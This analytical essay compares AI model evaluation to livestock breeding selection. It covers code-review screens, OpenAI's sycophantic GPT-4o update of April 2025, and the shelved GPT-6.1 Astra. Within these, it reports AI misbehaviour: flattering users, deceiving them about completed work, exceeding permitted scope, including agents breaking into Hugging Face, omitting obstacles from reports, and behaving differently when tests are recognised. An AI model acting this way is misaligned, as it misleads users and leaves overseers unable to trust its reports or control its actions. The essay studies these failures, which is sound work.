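There is little evidence yet on how well revision works without human feedback. In *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), a model from a different company reviewed an agent's patch, and the agent then decided what to change. In 40 completed runs on 12 issues, revision never changed whether a patch passed the hidden tests. The experiment was small and measured only test results, so it would have missed any improvement in readability. If a maintainer has to write the comments instead, revision takes up the time that the screen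 is supposed to save.

Another reply is that the tests were never meant to measure whether code is ready to merge. OpenAI points out that developers write them to check one specific change. A benchmark that measures only whether code works can still be useful for comparing models, and METR agrees that such benchmarks are informative. It also notes that the projects in its 2025 study have unusually high standards, and that many other projects have lower standards for documentation and style.

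Whether the missing traits matter therefore depends on who uses the code. Someone writing a throwaway script may only need it to work. But maintainers apply something closer to independent culling levels, and reject correct code if it is unreadable. Adding unit tests wouldn't show whether code is readable, just as adding plots didn't help when Cochran's field trial measured the wrong trait.

### Automated reviewers as a middle stage

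A developer could put an automated reviewer between the tests and the maintainer to catch bad code before a person reads it, but the results from 2026 are mostly discouraging.

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening stage for projects without ready-made tests. The system checks for errors introduced by a patch, generates new tests, and keeps only those that fail on the original code. A language model then decides any unresolved cases. On 121 submissions by an agent running GPT-5.4, the system rejected 76% of the defective ones but also 66% of the acceptable ones.

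The published rates are enough to work out the counts.

| Decision | Acceptable | Defective |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 4 | 15 |
| Undecided | 7 | 6 |
| Rejected | 21 | 68 |

Of the submissions that reached this stage, 26% were acceptable, compared with 21% of those it accepted, so a maintainer would have done no better with these than with a random selection. If the stage also passes on the submissions it was undecided about, the share rises to 34%, but it still discards 21 of the 32 acceptable submissions. Guo and colleagues call it a stress test and say it isn't yet reliable enough to use. Several of their reviewer models did far better when they saw the results of the official tests, and two classified all 122 submissions in that experiment correctly. But the official tests also defined which submissions counted as correct, so this shows that the models can use good evidence when they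 have it, but not whether they can recognise code that a maintainer would want.

*MathlibPR* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish contributions that are ready to merge from those that only pass the automatic build. It draws on the history of Mathlib, a library of mathematics written so that a computer can check the proofs, and uses the maintainers' decisions as the correct answers. None of the models or agents made this distinction reliably, even with access to the whole project.

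An automated reviewer's errors can also depend on which agent wrote the code. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three language models judge patches from 35 agent submissions to SWE-bench Verified and compared their verdicts with the test results. Among patches that failed the tests, the judges more often accepted those from more capable agents. The tests may have wrongly rejected some of these patches, and Li has not yet had people review them.

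A developer might try to correct for a judge's errors by measuring them on the previous version of an agent. In Li's data, this correction raised the average error in comparisons between old and new versions from 3.8 percentage points to 19.5. Li recommends checking a sample of each new version's output instead.

Some researchers have also tried to grade traits that unit tests leave out. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent reads the project, including its coding style, then writes criteria for judging a patch. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that asks agents to write tests for existing code, uses a language model to check whether they followed the project's conventions. It records the result, but only the completeness of the tests counts towards that part of the score, so an agent that ignores the conventions can still get full marks.

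## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Automated tests and a trial with users favoured the update, but some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The testers could report their doubts but could not block the release. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it four days later.

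The fault was *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI considered this a safety concern because it could affect users' mental health, make them emotionally dependent on the chatbot or encourage risky behaviour.

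OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post OpenAI published on 29 April. A longer post followed on 2 May. Both are OpenAI's own accounts of its mistake, and neither includes test scores.

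### How OpenAI reviewed an update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all meant to improve its personality and helpfulness. Each candidate went through several checks.

| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed sets of test material for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
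| Expert spot checks | How the model's behaviour felt to experienced staff who spent a lot of time with it | Some testers thought it slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether the model would help a malicious user, but also its answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| A/B test | How a small number of users reacted: thumbs up or down, choices between two answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

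If a model might be able to cause severe harm, such as by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, OpenAI also tested it for those abilities and had people attack it to find weaknesses.

OpenAI called its offline evaluations a proxy for how useful the model is to its users, so they count here as the cheap automated tests. The costly human evaluation was the spot checks, which staff informally called "vibe checks". In these, experienced model designers looked for problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. The designers knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave.

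OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch. It weighed everything else together, without written weights. It already tested for hallucinations (invented facts) and deception, but mainly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

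That culling level was also poorly suited to catching sycophancy. It dealt mostly with users who ask the model to help them do harm, but a sycophantic model can harm someone who only wants advice.

OpenAI accepted this model after experts had evaluated it, but should have rejected it. No further check remained before release, so the mistake affected users.

### Small changes tested separately

OpenAI screens many small training adjustments separately before combining them in one model, which it then evaluates for launch. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

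Even a good sycophancy test could have missed the problem at this stage. Suppose the old model flatters the user in 10% of its answers, and each of four changes adds two percentage points. If staff compare 500 answers from the old model with 500 from a model with one of the changes, the standard error of the difference is about two points, so a two-point increase would look like noise. The model with all four changes flatters the user in 18% of its answers. That increase of eight points is nearly four times its standard error, so the same test would almost certainly detect it.

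The example assumes that the effects add up. If the changes strengthen each other, testing them separately is even less informative. A developer has to run the same tests on the combined update as on the individual changes.

### Why user feedback raised both the score and the fault

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. OpenAI weights each signal, so the total score works like a selection index.

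The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

A small change in weights can reverse what training encourages. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 points more than a frank one on user feedback but 0.1 points less on the primary signal. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and user feedback has a weight of w, flattery changes the total reward by

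0.3 × w − 0.1

Flattery lowers the model's score by 0.04 points at a weight of 0.2 and raises it by 0.05 at a weight of 0.5, so training discourages flattery when the weight is below one third and encourages it above that. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI published no weights, but they show how a model can become more sycophantic even though nobody wanted it to and the old safeguard is still in place. Breeders would call the extra flattery a correlated response to selection for approval.

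The A/B test then measured much the same thing as the training reward. Both included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn approval was likely to do well whether or not its answers had improved. The same thing happened in machine translation, when Tencent trained its system on an automatic metric and the system then topped a ranking that used a closely related one. ChatGPT's raters were real people, so the result looked more like an independent human judgement than it was.

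A larger A/B test would still have measured approval, so it wouldn't have solved this. Averages can also hide harm to a minority. If 95% of users slightly prefer a warmer model and it makes the other 5% more distressed, the update still scores better on average. OpenAI acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail, and that it had not focused enough on how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

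The timing of feedback may have mattered too. In its first post, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records only a user's first reaction. Someone may enjoy praise for a business plan and rate the answer highly, then regret it after the plan fails.

This explanation is plausible. The best test would be to train the same update without the new feedback signal and compare the two models, but OpenAI did not report doing so. Memory, another suspected cause, made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

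User feedback still helped reveal the problem after the full release. OpenAI pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company didn't explain why the problem became clear within two days when the A/B test had looked good. Perhaps people who are annoyed enough to complain give reasons, which a thumbs-up doesn't include.

### The decision to release

None of the hands-on testers listed sycophancy as a finding, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results on several measures because of some staff members' vague impressions alone. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

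OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said that the testers had noticed something its other measures missed. But it had not decided in advance how many testers would have to object, how serious their objections would have to be, or whether an objection should lead to more testing. Without such rules, doubts that the testers could not explain were unlikely to outweigh favourable test results.

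### Behaviour as a reason to block a launch

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It would do so even if its only evidence was a proxy measurement or testers' impressions, and even if the A/B test looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

This amounts to a new culling level. Finney's objection to the selection index applies well here, because a chatbot's charm does not make up for encouraging a user's worst impulses.

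But a culling level needs a cut-off, and OpenAI didn't give one. Its commitment allows it to block a launch because of impressions but doesn't say when it must. That leaves more room for argument than the written thresholds developers use for dangerous capabilities. A vague minimum is better than none, since staff who object to a launch can now point to a policy, but the company may still set it aside when a launch date is close.

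To gather more information, OpenAI also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and give direct feedback, which might produce written complaints as well as ratings. Volunteers may not resemble ordinary users, though, and enthusiasts could be especially tolerant of a model's faults. The company wanted to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, let users choose among several personalities, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update beforehand because it expected the change to be minor.

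OpenAI now publishes far more about some kinds of model behaviour. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model of September 2026, has sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users about code and what the model does when its search tool is broken. It also covers mental health conversations with simulated users. None of its headings on model safety, health, hallucinations or alignment (how well a model does what people want of it) mentions sycophancy. OpenAI may test for sycophancy under another heading or without publishing the result, but an outsider can't tell from the headings whether the 2025 promise became a fixed minimum.

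### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI again had a candidate model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that was better in some ways and worse in others. This time it held the model back, although it had planned to release it in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report carried in Mint, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and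 sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

Those statements come from a named official. The Journal also reported, without naming anyone, that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. Reuters repeated the story in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, carried by CNA, but got no immediate comment from the company. The Journal's report contains no scores or cut-offs, and Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Journal didn't identify the two evaluations. It is also unclear how much of the evidence came from automated tests and how much from people who used the model.

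OpenAI's tests of the previous model suggest what the evaluations may have looked like. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permission in 48% of cases when tested without the released product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

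If OpenAI used the same test on GPT-6.1 Astra and required it to do at least as well, a single failure would have counted as a regression. Such a rule keeps a developer from losing earlier progress, but it needs some margin for chance. A model that oversteps in 1% of cases has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 trials, so a model that never failed in 100 trials could easily have the same rate.

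Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. The two traits probably conflict because persistence helps a model finish a hard task but also leads it past limits it should respect. Young's calculations showed that few candidates pass separate minimums when traits are negatively correlated. A weighted score might well have favoured GPT-6.1 Astra, but the minimum on behaviour stopped it.

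The decision was probably expensive, because OpenAI announced it a day before its annual developer conference, where it had launched models in the past. But it doesn't show that the company would now block a launch because of testers' impressions. The 2026 model had done worse on tests of traits that OpenAI already measured and cared about, which made the decision much easier than in 2025, when the evidence against the candidate was a feeling that nobody could quite explain.

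Outside pressure may also have contributed to the decision. The Hugging Face break-in was the best known of several incidents that summer, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined a call for slower development earlier in September. None of the reports links the decision to the promise made in 2025.

### The models that followed

OpenAI held back only one model in the generation. On 26 October it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on another GPT-6.1 model, GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, less than two months after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 Astra as its most capable model for complex professional projects.

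GPT-6.2 Astra had a weakness similar to one of the two that had stopped GPT-6.1. According to OpenAI's safety overview, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) probably covers this.

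So OpenAI doesn't seem to reject every model that reports less honestly than its predecessor. The regression in GPT-6.1 may have been larger, or OpenAI may have rejected it because of two regressions together. Without the scores and the cut-off for both models, nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-6.2 met the minimum that GPT-6.1 failed or OpenAI applied a different one.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz argues that evaluations will become more misleading over time, so similar scores may mean that alignment has got worse. He is a frequent critic of OpenAI's safety work, but the concern is reasonable, because if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score is a less reliable guide to how it will behave with users.

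Impressions of the released model were much less favourable than its scores. Most of the feedback Mowshowitz (2026) collected in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* was negative. The model could solve extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted. People who post opinions online are not a representative sample, so this feedback is weak evidence of how ordinary users felt. Altman gave it some support by writing that the new models were very smart but that OpenAI had more work to do on making them "nice to work with".

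### How far to trust testers' impressions

The best argument for trusting testers is that they can notice a problem nobody has written a test for. An automated evaluation measures what its designers had in mind, while a person who spends hours with a model may find it tiresome or oddly eager before knowing why. OpenAI's testers also judged the model without relying on the approval ratings that had shaped its training, so their doubts were more independent evidence than the A/B test results.

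The testers' record is less impressive than it may look in hindsight. Only some of them had doubts, they didn't identify sycophancy, and their complaints about tone and style could have been ordinary discomfort with something new. OpenAI described one update where the doubts turned out to be justified, but didn't say how often testers had objected to updates that then caused no trouble. Without that number, nobody can tell how reliably an objection predicts a problem.

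Expert judgement also varies in code review, which is a more definite task than judging a personality. The maintainers in METR's study rejected some patches that their own projects had already merged.

A rough calculation shows why the number of objections matters. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault, and five testers judge each update independently. Each tester objects to half of the faulty updates and a fifth of the good ones. The last column of the table assumes a delay would give OpenAI time to find and fix the fault.

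| What OpenAI knows | Chance that the update is faulty | Delay is worthwhile if a faulty release costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the testers | 5% | 20 times as much as a delay |
| At least one of five objects | 7% | 14 times as much |
| At least three of five object | 31% | 3.2 times as much |

With five testers, at least one would object to 67% of the good updates, so a single objection is weak evidence that an update is faulty. Three or more would object to only 6% of the good updates but to half of the faulty ones. Requiring three objections therefore makes unreliable testers much more useful, although it misses the other half of the faulty updates. OpenAI said only that "some" testers had doubts, so it is unclear whether three or more did.

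Real testers are less independent than this. They work for the same company, know the same guidelines and talk to each other, so three objections may amount to little more than one opinion. Recording each person's verdict before any discussion would help.

An objection can also lead to a specific test instead of stopping the launch. Such a test is often cheap because the previous version is still available for comparison. Testers could read 50 pairs of answers, one from each version, without knowing which is which, and choose the more flattering answer in each pair. If the versions were equally flattering, there would be only about a 0.3% chance of the new one being chosen 35 or more times. Somebody has to suspect flattery before running that test, so the testers would first need to explain exactly what felt off and find examples.

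Users may also disagree with the testers. A company that overrules its customers whenever its staff dislike a model's tone could end up with a product that only its staff like. This is a good reason not to give every tester a veto over style. The reason is weaker when the suspected fault makes users like the model more, because their approval then can't show whether the fault is there.

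## Early scores and single-trait goals in model training

In the cases so far, people used tests to choose among finished models or pieces of work. Developers also choose checkpoints to train further, which is closer to breeding. The next model starts from the chosen checkpoint's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), much as a calf starts from its parents' genes. The developer wants the checkpoint that will become the best model, which may not be the one with the best score now.

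Training can also resemble tandem selection, when developers work on one trait at a time and let others slip.

### Checkpoints that looked overtrained

During *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant, usually starting with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. One pass through the examples is called an *epoch*.

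Developers often decide when to stop training by watching the *validation loss*, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the words of example answers it hasn't trained on. When this loss starts to rise, the model has begun to memorise its training examples.

Screening by validation loss would have discarded the better models when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes fine-tuning GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts. The validation loss got worse after the first epoch, but people's ratings of the answers improved with further training.

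A model can get better while its loss rises, because a few confident mistakes can add a lot to the average loss. The loss on one word is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave that word. Suppose further training raises p from 0.6 to 0.9 for nine words out of ten and lowers it from 0.2 to 0.001 for the tenth. The average loss rises from 0.62 to 0.79, although the model now predicts nine of the ten words better.

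Ouyang and colleagues instead chose among these checkpoints with a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's rankings to predict which answer they would prefer. Its scores predicted human preferences better than the validation loss did. On single pairs of answers, reward models agreed 69.6% of the time with contractors whose rankings weren't in their training data. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

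After reinforcement learning, the final models were chosen by human ratings. This was sensible because the models had already been trained to score well on the reward model, which made its scores weaker evidence of quality. Tencent's translation system had likewise been trained to score well on automatic metrics.

Reinforcement learning started from separate checkpoints with only two epochs of fine-tuning and some pretraining text mixed in, not from the 16-epoch models. The team had compared only one and two epochs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a 16-epoch checkpoint would have been a worse starting point.

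### Predicting the result of reinforcement learning

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested that kind of question directly in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. Developers commonly fine-tune several versions of a model, then put the one with the highest test score through reinforcement learning. This second stage is the expensive one, and a single run took up to five days in these experiments. Separate teams often handle the two stages, and each tries to raise its own score.

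The researchers trained hundreds of models on maths problems, using more than a million GPU hours. They put weak-looking candidates through reinforcement learning as well as strong ones, so the comparison includes results for models that a screen would have rejected. Most screens lack those results.

For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the score after fine-tuning explained 43% of the variation in the final score, a correlation of about 0.66. That makes it quite a good screen by the standards of Cochran's field trials, though some of its errors were systematic.

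| Model and change in fine-tuning | Score before reinforcement learning | Score after it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B, more epochs on the same examples | Rose for up to four epochs | Stopped rising after two |
| Mistral 12B, the shortest solutions instead of random ones | Rose faster | Significantly lower |
| Qwen3 4B, more epochs on the same examples | Far above the untuned model | Fell |
| Qwen3 4B, more examples | Rose substantially | Stayed the same |

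Short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly but gains less from them. Repeating the same examples seems to narrow the range of solutions the model generates, so reinforcement learning has fewer different solutions to learn from. A developer who selects on the early score will therefore tend to favour easy or repetitive training data.

Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One is *Pass@64*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. The ordinary score, Pass@1, is the share it solves in a single attempt. The general formula for one problem is

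Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of answers collected, c is how many of them are correct, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n.

Suppose model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. A has the higher Pass@1 (50% against 30%), but its Pass@64 is still 50%, while B's is almost 100%. Reinforcement learning makes correct answers more frequent, so it can improve B on every problem, but on half of them A produces no correct answers to reinforce.

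The other predictor is validation loss. Models with a higher loss gained less from reinforcement learning. The table shows the rank correlation between each prediction and the final result.

| What varied in fine-tuning | Model | Pass@1 | Validation loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
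| Which examples | Llama 8B | 0.69 | Not comparable | 0.94 |
| Which examples | Mistral 12B | 0.70 | Not comparable | 0.98 |

The losses in the last two rows aren't comparable because each model was trained on a different kind of data, and the loss partly reflects how much that data differs from the test examples.

We can roughly estimate the benefit of this improvement by treating these figures as ordinary correlations. For the last row, a developer who picks the highest-scoring of ten candidates can expect a gain of 0.70 × 1.54, or 1.08 standard deviations, with Pass@1 and 1.51 with Pass@64.

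Validation loss worked well here but would have been a poor guide for OpenAI's team in 2022, because they wanted to know how good the fine-tuned model's answers were. The aim here is to find out how much the model can still improve, and a model that has memorised its examples can give good answers now but have less room to improve. A developer therefore needs to know what will happen to the candidates next before judging whether a screening test is good.

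Kang and colleagues recommend a staged screen in which the developer first discards candidates that have both a lower score and a higher loss than others, then ranks the rest by Pass@64. They measured Pass@64 by collecting 256 answers per problem. This takes a lot of compute if the answers are long, but usually less than a five-day training run for each candidate would.

The correlations exclude Qwen3, the model whose early scores were least informative. Its final scores hardly depended on fine-tuning, so there was little for any test to predict. The study also covers only maths and one method of reinforcement learning, and its final evaluation is automated too. Pass@64 in maths may predict later maths scores very well but be no guide to how well the model writes.

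### GPT-5.2 and writing quality

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it did particularly well on a benchmark of professional tasks in fields such as law and accounting, and on tests of coding and mathematical reasoning. Users complained about its prose. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* describes a meeting with developers on 26 January 2026, where someone asked Altman about feedback that the writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read".

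Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) reports that users had found GPT-5.2's writing less fluid than that of earlier releases, particularly GPT-4.5. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman said of the writing, according to TechRadar. He said OpenAI had decided, "for good reason", to put most of its effort into making the model "super good at intelligence, reasoning, coding, engineering". He hoped later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5.

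OpenAI worked mainly on one group of traits in one release and promised to work on another later, which is close to tandem selection. The breeders calculated that this approach gains less than improving both together, unless one trait is much more important.

Altman's remarks are weak evidence about the cause, though. He described where the effort went, but gave no measurements of writing quality and didn't say what the training did to the model. Training on code and reasoning may have damaged the writing. Or the writing may not have changed while users' expectations rose, or GPT-5.2 may never have had the qualities that people liked in GPT-4.5. Dairy researchers could tell such explanations apart because Minnesota had kept an unselected herd. The equivalent here would be to train the same model with and without the extra work on coding, then have readers compare the prose.

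### Abilities lost in later training

Researchers have run controlled experiments of this kind on smaller models, though they did not test whether writing got worse. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) started with a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 that could already follow instructions. They trained each copy of it on one new task, which was maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers.

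They then tested the copies on six unrelated benchmarks of abilities the model already had, including common sense, general knowledge, following instructions and coding. Because training settings affect how much a model learns and forgets, they trained dozens of copies and compared each method's best trade-offs between the two.

The copies trained with reinforcement learning improved on the new task and kept their earlier abilities almost unchanged, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning consistently lost earlier abilities as they improved. The loss was worst in maths, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop on the other benchmarks. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when fine-tuned on chemistry, so using a larger model didn't solve the problem.

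The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task. The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p₀(y) × ln(p₀(y) / p(y))

Here p₀(y) is the probability of an answer y before training, p(y) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions and the model originally gives each half of the time. If training shifts the split to 60–40, the divergence is 0.02. If the split becomes 90–10, the divergence is 0.51, although the model is no more accurate. Fine-tuning can cause the larger shift if the examples all use one kind of solution. Reinforcement learning tends to cause a smaller shift because it starts from answers the model already gives.

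The divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. It explained 96% in a much simpler experiment, in which a small network learned to classify digits and clothing and was then trained further on digits alone. Measures of how much that network's weights had changed explained only 34% to 58%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the explanation directly on the small network. They calculated which correct labels would change the network's answers least and fine-tuned it on those. It then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. So the important difference is how far training moves the network from the old model, and reinforcement learning is one way to keep that distance short.

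This warns developers about traits they don't test, with little extra work. They can measure the divergence with only prompts from the new task, so they can compare two equally good checkpoints and choose the one that diverged less. However, the divergence doesn't show which ability got worse, and nobody knows whether the relationship holds for the largest models. The six benchmarks also don't measure prose.

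That last limit matters because reinforcement learning may harm writing in ways that ordinary benchmarks miss. A model can keep its score on general knowledge while telling much the same story each time. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of fiction by language models, cites research in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made outputs less varied than supervised fine-tuning did. It also cites a finding that models do better at creative writing before post-training than after it.

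Strong claims that post-training erodes a model's abilities need some caution. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) counted the questions that models answered correctly before post-training and wrongly afterwards. An average score can hide these losses if the model gains as many correct answers as it loses. By this stricter count, turning pretrained models into assistants or reasoning models caused low to moderate forgetting overall, along with moderate to large gains in maths and logic.

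### From one goal to a weighted sum

OpenAI had run into the problem with InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning on people's preferences made the model's answers more popular but lowered its scores on several standard tests, a loss the researchers called an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they kept training the model on pretraining text at the same time. Leaving out some notation, the combined goal was

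goal = reward − β × drift + γ × fit to pretraining text

The reward is the reward model's score. Drift measures how far the answers have moved from those of the fine-tuned model, and the last term is high when the model still predicts ordinary text well. The weights β and γ were 0.02 and 27.8.

This moves training from tandem selection towards an index. Pretraining had built up one set of abilities, and reinforcement learning then trained another with little to protect the first. The new term made both count at every step. The term measures the old abilities only indirectly, by how well the model predicts ordinary text.

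The table gives results for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters and worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning alone | With pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation from French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
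| TruthfulQA, share of true answers | 28.4 | 75.5 | 71.2 |

The added text recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. People liked the answers about as much as before. But the model became somewhat less truthful, and the drop was much larger, from 94% to 61% true answers, when the prompt also included an instruction to answer only if certain. Truthfulness wasn't a separate term in the goal, so it could fall while the weighted sum improved.

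The researchers chose γ using scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, where a value of at least 20 reversed the losses on a small model. The other tests are therefore fairer evidence that the method works in general. Mixing in the text roughly doubled the training time. When the researchers trained a small model for twice as many rounds, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP again fell slightly below GPT-3's, so a weight that preserves a trait in one training run may not preserve it in a longer one.

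These results partly conflict with those of *RL's Razor*, a later study in which reinforcement learning hardly harmed old abilities. A fine-tuned model of the same size scored 65.9 on SQuADv2, so most of the fall to 52.0 probably happened during reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising the penalty on drift to 100 times its usual value, but the scores didn't recover. The results may differ because they rewarded a prediction of what people like, while the later study rewarded correct answers to narrow tasks. Developers shouldn't assume that reinforcement learning is harmless to other traits just because it was in three experiments on a small model.

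In a more recent comparison, *RLMR* (2025) trained a model on a writing reward alone. The model's writing score rose from 6.14 to 6.35, but the share of instructions it followed fell from 74.8% to 68.4% on one benchmark and from 83.4% to 80.4% on another. With a weighted sum of rewards for writing and for following instructions, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 7.13 in writing and still followed instructions reasonably well. A more elaborate way of mixing the rewards raised the writing score to 7.93.

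Training on writing alone also produced worse content than the mixed methods. Breeders would expect this if the two traits support each other, since a story that ignores half of the request is seldom good. It could also mean that a single reward is easier to exploit. In either case, the weighted sum improved the trait that the single goal was meant to maximise.

### Retraining a neglected trait

A developer can repair a neglected trait much faster than a breeder. Fertility in Holstein cows took many years to recover, whereas Altman promised better writing within seven weeks of GPT-5.2's release.

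Retraining can also take much less computation than building a new model. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used less than 2% as much as GPT-3's pretraining, even with the extra text. That ratio is from 2022, and developers may now devote a much larger share of computation to later training.

Developers also still have the old model and can restore parts of it, whereas a breeder can't return a few of a cow's genes to an earlier version. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method that restores selected layers of a model to their state before post-training. Across jokes, poems and stories by models from three families, the method raised the variety of the output by 42.5% on average and lowered quality by 2.1%. An automated judge scored the quality, so human readers might see a larger loss or none.

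Tandem selection therefore does less harm in AI than in cattle, at least when someone notices the neglected trait. Users noticed GPT-5.2's prose because they saw it in every answer. A decline in some rarely used ability, or in honesty about work that users don't check, could continue through several releases. Developers would then have to find which change caused it, and later models might already depend on that change.

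Repairing one trait can also damage another. The writing reward in *RLMR* reduced the model's ability to follow instructions, and a developer who retrained that ability without continuing to reward writing might lose part of the improvement in prose. Alternating between traits in this way is still tandem selection, with shorter generations. To avoid it, the developer has to keep testing the traits that earlier releases improved.

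Problems with other traits can also delay a repair. GPT-6.1 Astra was reportedly better at writing than its predecessors, but OpenAI held it back because of its behaviour.

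## Automated safety tests before expert red-teaming and trials

Developers also use cheap automated tests to decide which models experts should examine for danger. A high score suggests that the model could help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A model with a low score may get no further study.

If a screen for quality misses a good model, the developer loses a better product, but if a screen for danger misses a dangerous model, the developer may release it without anyone having examined the hazard.

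### OpenAI's written rule

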